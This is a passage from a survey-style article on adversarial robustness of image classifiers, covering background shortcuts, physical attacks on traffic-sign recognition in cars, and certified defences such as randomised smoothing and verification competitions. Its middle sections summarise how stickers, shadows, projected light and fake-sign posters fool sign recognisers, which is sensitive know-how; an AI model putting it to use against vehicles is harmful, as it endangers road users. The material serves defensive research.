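
With 50 examples, 1,000 features, $s = 6$ and a test attack of strength 5, the error under attack is about 9% after ordinary training and about 41% after training against the same attack.

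With 1,000 noisy features, the 50 examples lie so far apart that a classifier can separate them using noise alone. Ordinary training still relies mainly on the useful feature, because its value of 6 makes it the easiest way to tell the classes apart. The training attack shrinks this value to 1, which makes the noise relatively more useful for separating the training examples, so the classifier gives it more weight. The classifier then depends less on the feature that the attacker can change, but it makes so many more ordinary mistakes that the total error rises.

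The paper tested this on photographs of water birds and land birds, cut out and pasted onto randomly chosen scenes. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird but not its surroundings. With few training pictures, adversarial training against this attack gave lower robust accuracy than ordinary training. The same happened when the attacker could add motion blur to the bird, and in a CIFAR-10 test where small black squares covered part of the object. In the CIFAR-10 test, adversarial training helped once there were enough training pictures.

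Nobody appears to have repeated this with traffic signs, but it could happen with the rare classes in GTSRB. Training a network on those classes against severe darkness might teach it to rely on the trees behind the signs.

### What the background contributes

A background can weaken a classifier even if nothing in it is confusing, because it gives the attacker more pixels to change. In the simple classifier that adds up weighted values, suppose the digit covers 1,000 of the 3,072 values, each with a weight of 0.01, and the background covers the other 2,072, each with a weight of 0.005. If the attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, changes to the digit can shift the score by up to 0.31, and changes to the background by up to 0.33.

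Varied backgrounds should help the network ignore the wall behind a digit. If the wall is unrelated to the digit, then with enough training pictures the best weights for the wall are close to zero. With few pictures, one digit may happen to appear on brick more often than the others, and the network will give brick some weight.

Neighbouring digits in SVHN are harder to ignore, because the same shape determines the label only when it is in the middle of the picture. They are also often as bright as the central digit. An attacker who fades the central digit leaves its neighbours clearly visible. Low contrast and clutter could therefore make each other worse, though this is only a guess.

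A different problem arises when the background predicts the label. If most water birds in a training set appear in front of water, a network can learn to recognise the water instead of the birds. An attack of 8 levels can't turn a blue lake into a green forest, so adversarial training doesn't discourage this shortcut. It might even strengthen the shortcut, since the finer details of the bird are easier to attack. Such a network could do well under AutoAttack and fail on a duck in a field. The paper with the pasted birds avoided this problem by choosing scenes at random, so its results don't show how large the problem is.

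A network can more easily learn to use backgrounds to recognize classes in GTSRB than in SVHN, where house walls have little to do with the digits on them. All the frames of a GTSRB sign share a background, so about seven backgrounds are enough to identify every training picture in the rarest classes. These backgrounds don't help on the official test set, which shows other signs. The tests of CausalDiff on traffic signs did not swap backgrounds. Pasting each sign onto the backgrounds of other classes and then running AutoAttack would show how much a defended network relies on the background.

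## Do these results carry over to signs on the road?

These results carry over to road signs only to a limited extent. Robust accuracy on GTSRB measures resistance to faint changes spread over a whole digital image, while someone who tampers with a real sign makes a large change to part of it. Training against faint changes gives only modest protection against stickers. A car also does more than classify single images. In tests of four recent car models, attacks failed to hide the sign in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. But in a later study, attacks made two cars display nonexistent signs in 97% of passes.

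### What a physical attack can change

A sticker changes only the pixels it covers, but it can turn them from white to black. Suppose a sticker covers 7×7 pixels of a 32×32 image, about 5% of the picture. In the simple classifier that adds up weighted values, with every weight at 0.01, moving the sticker's 147 values across the full scale shifts the score by 1.47, while the 8/255 attack on all 3,072 values shifts it by only 0.96. The sticker can therefore do more damage while leaving 95% of the image unchanged, but the usual threat model excludes it by limiting the change in each value to 8 levels.

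An attacker on the road also faces difficulties that do not arise when PGD is run on digital images. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out that distance and angle change as a car approaches, that light and weather vary, and that printers reproduce colours imperfectly. A camera may also fail to record a very faint pattern. Physical attacks therefore tend to use bold shapes.

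PGD searches for the most harmful change to one image, while a physical attacker searches for a single pattern that works on average over many images of the same sign. These images include photographs taken from different positions and versions with simulated changes in brightness and perspective. A pattern that is ideal from 5 metres may fail from 20, so the attacker usually accepts a weaker effect in each view to make the pattern work more reliably across all of them.

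### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two undefended networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, whose weights they knew. LISA-CNN recognises 17 kinds of American sign. GTSRB-CNN, which was also used in the CausalDiff tests, was trained on the German signs, with the German stop signs replaced by American ones.

Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. They then filmed it from a car that approached from about 75 metres at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the specific wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

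| Network | Chosen wrong answer | Success in stationary photographs | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The success rates understate the number of mistakes because they include only the wrong answer the attack was aiming for. GTSRB-CNN recognised the stop sign from only two of the 15 positions, and from one other it classified the sign as "keep right", which did not count as a success.

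These networks had an easier task than a car has because the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With less exact crops, LISA-CNN was still wrong 90% of the time and gave the attacker's chosen answer 70% of the time, while GTSRB-CNN was wrong every time and gave the chosen answer 60% of the time. A car must first find the sign, using a network called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that the altered signs did not fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool one detector, YOLO.

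### Shadows, projectors and infrared light

An attacker can also change a sign's appearance without touching it. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched for the triangular shadow most likely to fool a network. A typical shadow reduces lightness to 43% of the original. On digital images, excluding those that were already dark, such shadows fooled LISA-CNN on 98.2% of signs and a GTSRB network on 90.5%. Outdoors, the team shaded an American 25 mph sign with a piece of cardboard. The network misclassified the sign in all 220 frames of a video and labelled it 35 mph in 96% of them.

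Adding random shadows to the training images raised the share of GTSRB signs that resisted the attack from 9.5% to 25.6%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The gain was larger on the American signs, from 1.7% to 40.9%. Zhong and colleagues used random shadows because finding the worst shadow for every training image would have taken too long. Full adversarial training against shadows might work better, since random shadows are much weaker than the worst ones, just as random noise is much weaker than PGD.

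Light-based attacks depend heavily on the lighting conditions. The shadow attack needs one strong light source. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected patterns onto a stop sign and made networks miss or misread it in up to 99% of frames, but only when the surroundings were not bright. An office projector can add about 2,000 lux to a square metre, while a sunny day provides around 18,000. Adversarial training against the projections stopped most attacks but lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

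The newest version uses infrared light, which people cannot see. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a spinning infrared display in front of two signs and fooled classifiers from up to 20 metres away, with high success rates across 12 models. The camera's exposure must last at least one full turn of the display, so the attack works only at night and dawn. It also fails if the camera has an infrared filter, so adding a filter is a simple defence that requires no change to the classifier.

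### Does pixel-level adversarial training stop stickers?

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested this directly in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They trained small networks on 16 kinds of American sign and added adversarial stickers to digital pictures of 40 stop signs. The pixel-level defence was adversarial training with epsilon rising in stages to 16 levels. Another defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common prediction.

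| Training or defence | Clean accuracy, all signs | Stop signs recognised under the strongest sticker attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7% | 25.0% |
| Pixel-level adversarial training | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Occlusion training, fast search | 95.8% | 84.0% |
| Occlusion training, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |

The pixel-trained network classified 86.8% of signs correctly under the kind of attack it had trained for (20 steps of PGD at 8 levels), compared with 24.7% for the ordinary network. It still misread more than half of the stop signs with stickers. The two tests used different sets of signs, but the difference in accuracy is large, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the usual threat model is a poor match for physical attacks.

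Occlusion training, their own method, replaces the faint change in adversarial training with a small rectangle:

1. Slide a grey 7×7 square over the training image and find the position where it raises the loss most. The fast version checks only the ten most promising positions.
2. Run PGD inside the square, where it may change the pixel values by a large amount.
3. Train the network on the result with the original label.

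The full search lowers clean accuracy by 6.2 points, a substantial loss on such easy images. The fast search lowers it by 2.9 points and still lets the model recognise twice as many stickered signs as pixel-level training does. With only 40 stop signs, chance could explain much of the 6.5-point difference between the two searches, but not their lead over pixel-level training.

Pixel-level training did give some protection in a second test, where a single patch had to work on many different signs. When the patch covered 10% of the image, the ordinary network had 58.6% accuracy, the pixel-trained one 70.2% and the best occlusion-trained one 89.3%. But on photographs of faces, pixel-level training made the network more vulnerable to small patches. Training against patches doesn't protect well against pixel attacks either, as the occlusion-trained network's low score in the CausalDiff tests showed.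 Researchers have since used training on covered signs to support proofs of robustness to patches, as in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*.

All the stickers in Wu and colleagues' tests were digital. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with printed ones. Two paper bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign, and four networks classified photographs taken from 0.8 to 4.6 metres away. Ordinary versions of the networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and defended versions did so in 12. This is a small sample, and the researchers had designed the bars to fool other networks. An attacker with access to the defended networks could probably fool them more often.

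### Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers do not publish their sign-recognition networks, so an attacker usually has to design a pattern on a public network and hope that it also works on the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs made this way consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, but a result from one car is weak evidence about others.

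*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, describes a broader test. The team used four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They tested three published attacks, including one by Eykholt and colleagues, designed to make a car miss a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They built each attack using two public detectors. Because not every car recognises both signs, this left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. Each car drove past every altered sign three times.

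Two combinations succeeded on all three passes, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar networks. Both successful combinations fooled the same car's stop-sign recognition, but that car still read altered speed-limit signs correctly.

The tests took place at 8 km/h on a sunny rooftop car park. A faster car has less time to see a sign, so hiding one might be easier at normal speeds. Wang and colleagues also did not test attacks that turn one sign into another, which are the closest physical equivalent of an error on GTSRB. The cars' networks are secret, so nobody outside the companies knows whether adversarial training contributed to the failures.

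### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Many cars keep a sign's detection in memory after the sign is gone. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for no more than three seconds, but these cars keep it until they have passed the sign's position.

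Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and the attack works on each with probability $p$. To hide a real sign, the attack must work every time. To create a false one, it needs to work only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^m.$$

If an attack has five independent chances, each with a 50% success rate, hiding a sign succeeds in only 3% of approaches because it must work all five times. Faking a sign succeeds in 97% because it needs to work only once. An average over single images would give 50% for both.

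In one test against a known detector, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10.0% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres away. A car that stores its detections from earlier frames would almost certainly detect the sign at that distance. Wang and colleagues estimate that the attack succeeds over a whole approach 6.6% of the time. Their formula treats the chances of success as independent, but an attack that works in one frame is likely to work in the next, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

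The cars' memory of signs cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. All six attacks on stop-sign recognition failed against the one car that did not remember signs, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. Another major reason is probably that attacks transfer poorly from public networks to the cars' own networks.

Memory should make false signs more dangerous, and a newer study supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that detectors mistake for signs. Only 21% of the people they surveyed thought the posters showed a real sign. The team drove two commercial cars past the posters ten times in each scenario and cleared the cars' memory between passes. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign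 in 97% of passes.

A misread sign shown on the dashboard may not lead to an accident. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that succeeded against a detector more than 70% of the time had no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. But Ma and colleagues found that a false stop sign made a simulated car stop in all ten runs. Three earlier kinds of poster never made it stop, mainly because the detector recognised them too late for the car to react.

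### What a GTSRB figure predicts about a vehicle

For CausalDiff, Zhang and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 82.6% on GTSRB over several attacks. Most signs on the road have no attacker, so clean accuracy is a better guide than this figure to how often a car with this classifier would misread a sign. The 82.6% also gives little indication of the error rate on a sign with a well-designed sticker, which could be close to 100%, as it was for some undefended networks.

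The score predicts how the classifier would respond if someone altered the digital image after the camera took it. It can also help compare two classifiers tested with the same attack and image preparation. If the tests by Wu and colleagues are representative, a classifier that scores high after pixel-level training also has some resistance to stickers, but much less than its score suggests.

GTSRB cannot measure whether a classifier is fooled by false signs, because every picture contains a sign and the classifier must choose one of 43 kinds, with no option for "no sign". False signs have been the most reliable attack on recent commercial cars. An average over images also does not show whether mistakes are scattered or repeated. A car that sees a sign in 30 frames can correct a few scattered errors by majority vote, but not the same error in every frame. A more useful figure would be the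 share of complete approaches to a sign in which the vehicle acts on the correct sign, tested with stickers and posters designed against its own network.

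## How much accuracy remains when robustness must be proved?

Requiring a proof of robustness lowers accuracy far more than training against attacks does. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a recent network trained to make proofs possible has 57.2% clean accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. The best adversarially trained network has 93.7% clean accuracy and classifies 73.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack. A defence for traffic signs certifies 60% of test images against small patches, but in 2026 no verification program could prove any of 45 robustness claims about compact sign classifiers.

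### Why surviving AutoAttack is not a proof

At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image can take up to 17 levels, so the attacker can choose among as many as $17^{3072}$ pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits. AutoAttack tries a few thousand of them, so even if those all fail, another picture may still fool the network.

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. A low certified accuracy may therefore mean that the network is easy to fool, or only that available methods can't prove it robust. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network that is easy to certify isn't necessarily robust. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance from any image to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

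A certificate guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore count an image towards certified accuracy only if the network also labels it correctly.

### Guarantees against different changes

Certified accuracies for L-infinity, L2 and patch attacks cannot be ranked together, because each guarantee covers changes that the others do not. The table shows three limits applied to a 32×32 colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1.

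| Change to the image | L2 distance | Within L-infinity 8/255? | Within L2 0.5? | Within one 5×5 patch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 levels | 1.74 | Yes | No | No |
| One value moves by 100 levels | 0.39 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A 5×5 square turns from black to white | 8.66 | No | No | Yes |

A network with 60% certified accuracy against patches could therefore have none against the first change.

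### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a provable L2 guarantee by letting it vote on noisy copies of the image:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value.
2. Classify each copy. The class with the most votes is the answer.
3. Use the vote counts to calculate a safe lower bound $p_A$ on the probability of the winning class, and a safe upper bound $p_B$ on that of the runner-up.
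4. If $p_A$ is not above $p_B$, give no answer. Otherwise, calculate the radius within which the answer cannot change.

The most successful form of the guarantee, according to *Position* (2025), is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the winning class has a probability of at least 0.9. The other classes then share at most 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64.

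The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. In this example, a change of length 0.3 can reduce the winning class's probability from 90% to 75% at worst. The probability could fall to 50%, costing the class its majority, only if the change reached a length of 0.64.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them by sampling. If the model classifies 900 of 1,000 copies as "otter", the true probability might be below 90%. With a 0.1% risk of error, the lower bound is about 87%, and the radius shrinks to about 0.55. Using more copies reduces this loss but takes more computation, and a small risk of a false certificate always remains.

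The noise level also limits the largest radius that can be proved. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, they prove only that the winning class has a probability above 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. The largest radius is therefore about 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 1.9 with 0.5. But a standard deviation of 0.5 is about 128 pixel levels, enough to hide the details that distinguish dog breeds.

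Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee in this form. In their ImageNet experiments, clean accuracy was 67% with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0, compared with 76.5% for the undefended ResNet-50 on RobustBench. With noise of 0.25, the smoothed network had 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 but none at a radius of 1. With noise of 0.5 it had 37% at a radius of 1, and with noise of 1.0 it had 12% at a radius of 3.

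*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, the new method certifies 76% to 81% of images at an L1 radius of 3, while the earlier methods it was compared with certify at most 29%. L1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image. An attacker who moves every value 8 levels reaches a distance of 96, so a radius of 3 is small by comparison.

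The method gains its speed by treating the network as linear near each image. Real networks are not exactly linear there, so the certificates are proofs only if the calculation also accounts for the approximation error. The jump from 29% to 81% is a reason to check this carefully.

### Networks with bounded sensitivity

A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If $L$ is known, the lead of the top score over the runner-up gives a certificate directly. For L2 changes, Brau and colleagues give the radius as

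$$C(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where $F_y(x)$ is the top score. With a constant of 1, a score of 3.0 for otter and 2.0 for beaver certifies a radius of 0.71. The certificate takes one run of the network and carries no statistical risk.

A useful value of $L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a safe bound, but if each of 20 layers can double a change, the bound is about a million. Even a lead of 10 points would then certify a radius of only 0.000007. The real sensitivity is usually much lower, because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most.

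Researchers therefore build networks from layers that cannot amplify changes to their input. Layers that shrink changes are safe too, but they also shrink the differences between classes. If 20 layers each reduce a useful difference by 10%, only 12% of it remains. Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems because they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.

Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most of these networks had 32 million weights or fewer, and many could not fit CIFAR-100 well. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) greatly reduces this computation by treating each training update as a small rotation, which a few matrix multiplications can approximate. Once per epoch, it replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one so that small errors don't build up.

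They also replaced convolutions, which networks usually use to combine neighbouring parts of an image. They proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its features one position sideways, up or down, and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them.

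With these changes, Hu and colleagues trained ImageNet models with one to two billion weights. Certified accuracy at an L2 limit of 1 was up to 8% higher than for earlier networks of this kind, and it kept rising with model size. On CIFAR-100, their networks also had higher clean and certified accuracy than the earlier ones.

On ImageNet, an L2 limit of 1 allows each of the 150,528 values in a crop to change by about two thirds of a pixel level if the change is spread evenly. Changing every value by the usual 4 levels gives an L2 distance of 6.1, far outside the guarantee.

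### Training on bounds

Proofs against L-infinity changes usually start from a range for every pixel value, such as 0.4 to 0.6. From these ranges, the program calculates the range of each neuron in the first layer, then in the second, and so on up to the class scores. The image is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

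These ranges always contain the true values but are often much too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy the same pixel, whose range is 0.2 wide, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a program that treats the two ranges as independent gets −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can make the final ranges useless. Bound-based training adds the calculated ranges to the loss, so the network learns weights that keep them narrow.

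*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six convolutional networks trained this way. After training, a slower and more exact program spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The TinyImageNet images are 64×64 pixels.

| Dataset and L-infinity epsilon | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
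|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 8/255, the verifier left so few images undecided that the standard network's true robust accuracy cannot be much above 37%. The network is easy to fool on most images, so a better verifier would hardly help. Keeping the ranges narrow restricts what the network can learn, which lowers both clean accuracy and robustness. The comparison with the best adversarially trained network exaggerates this loss, because that network is much larger and was trained with generated images.

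At 2/255, the verifier matters more. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may be more robust.

### What verification programs can decide

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. In a typical image problem, a program receives a network, a picture and a set of allowed changes to the picture. It must prove that none of these changes affects the network's answer, produce an altered picture that gets a different answer, or give up. A program earns 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for a wrong one.

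The leading programs calculate ranges as described above. If the ranges are too wide, the programs split the problem at a neuron that could be either on or off and examine the two cases separately, with narrower ranges in each. In the worst case, 100 undecided neurons lead to $2^{100}$ cases, so the programs have to stop at a time limit on most large problems.

The table shows the 2026 results of the winning program, α,β-CROWN.

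| Problems | Number | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet, one network with 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits, SVHN and CIFAR-10 combined | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| GTSRB, three binarised networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These shares are not certified accuracies. The CIFAR-100 problems exclude images that a simple method could already certify. Some of the ImageNet problems let the attacker change only one pixel, and the three slowest each took more than 17 minutes. The row that includes SVHN covers small, fully connected networks, a third of them trained without any defence. It combines the results for SVHN with those for two other datasets, so it gives no certified accuracy for SVHN.

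Verification programs can also contain mistakes. In 2026, the organisers rejected one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Ladner and colleagues hope that programs will eventually have to supply proofs that other software can check.

### No proofs for 45 traffic-sign problems

The GTSRB problems come from *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023). The problems use binarised networks, in which most or all weights are either +1 or −1, so the networks are small enough for cheap hardware in a car. The largest takes up 226 KiB, compared with 6,932 KiB in ordinary number format.

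| Input size | Weights | Clean accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 1.78 million | 96.5% |
| 48×48 | 0.91 million | 95.3% |
| 30×30 | 1.01 million | 81.5% |

For each network, the benchmark has three test images and five L-infinity limits: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 pixel levels. The programs had eight minutes for each of the 45 problems. In 2026, α,β-CROWN disproved robustness in 36 problems, Vibecheck in 22 and PyRAT in one. None of the three proved any image robust, and no program solved the remaining nine problems.

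The results come in groups of five, in which the allowed change apparently runs from 1 level to 15. If so, the nine unsolved problems allow only small changes, 1 level in eight of them and 3 in the ninth. The program would then have made the network misclassify all nine images with changes of at most 5 levels, so none of the images would be robust at the usual limit of 8. Nine images are too few for a good estimate of robust accuracy, which could still be as high as about 28%. The networks also appear to have had no adversarial training, so the result doesn't apply to defended sign classifiers.

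Binarised networks are hard to verify because many of their neurons output +1 for a positive input and −1 for a negative one. If the input could lie anywhere from −0.01 to 0.01, the output could be −1 or +1, so the calculated range widens from 0.02 to 2. An ordinary neuron's output range would be about as wide as its input range, or narrower.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. No program from the 2022 competition could handle it. In 2023, α,β-CROWN answered 39 of the 45 problems, but the organisers penalised three answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Postovan and Erașcu give 36 as the highest number solved, the same as in 2026, though the 2026 run had no penalties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked programs. The 2026 competition had 13, but only three of them solved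 any traffic-sign problem.

### Certified protection against patches on signs

Robustness to patches is easier to prove because a defender can cover part of the image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applies an existing method, PatchCleanser, to GTSRB. The attacker may put any pattern in one square patch covering 2.4% of the image, or 5×5 pixels of a 32×32 image. The defence uses 36 overlapping 9×9 masks, placed so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it lies.

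1. Classify the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every possible second mask.
3. If a minority answer stays the same under all the second masks, return it. Otherwise, return the majority answer.

To certify an unattacked test image, the program checks all 666 ways of applying one or two masks. If the classifier gives the correct label every time, no patch of the allowed size can change the final answer. Suppose a patch makes the classifier mistake some masked copies for a different sign. It still labels the copy whose mask covers the patch correctly, and adding any second mask doesn't change that label. A wrong minority answer changes to the correct one when a second mask covers the patch, so the defence rejects the wrong answer.

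This proof almost always fails on traffic signs with an ordinary classifier. A mask in the middle of a speed-limit sign can hide the digits, which makes 30, 50 and 80 look alike. In a small network trained from scratch, each of the four central masks raised the error to between 50% and 59%, compared with about 3% for masks at the border. The program could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

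Mask-aware training covers every training image with two of the defence's own masks, placed more often at central positions, so the network learns to use whatever remains visible. The table shows the results on 2,000 randomly chosen test images.

| Classifier and training | Clean accuracy without masks | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with the defence under a patch attack |
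|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The best version has 5.5 points lower clean accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50 without masks, but its robustness is proved for 1,200 of the 2,000 signs. Its true accuracy against the worst possible patches lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. The 85.7% is probably too high, because the attack was designed to fool the classifier without its masks, and a patch designed against the whole defence could lower accuracy further.

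The guarantee covers one small square patch in a digital image, so it might not cover several separate stickers like those in the stop-sign attacks. Larger masks would protect against larger patches, but would also hide more of the sign and make certification harder.
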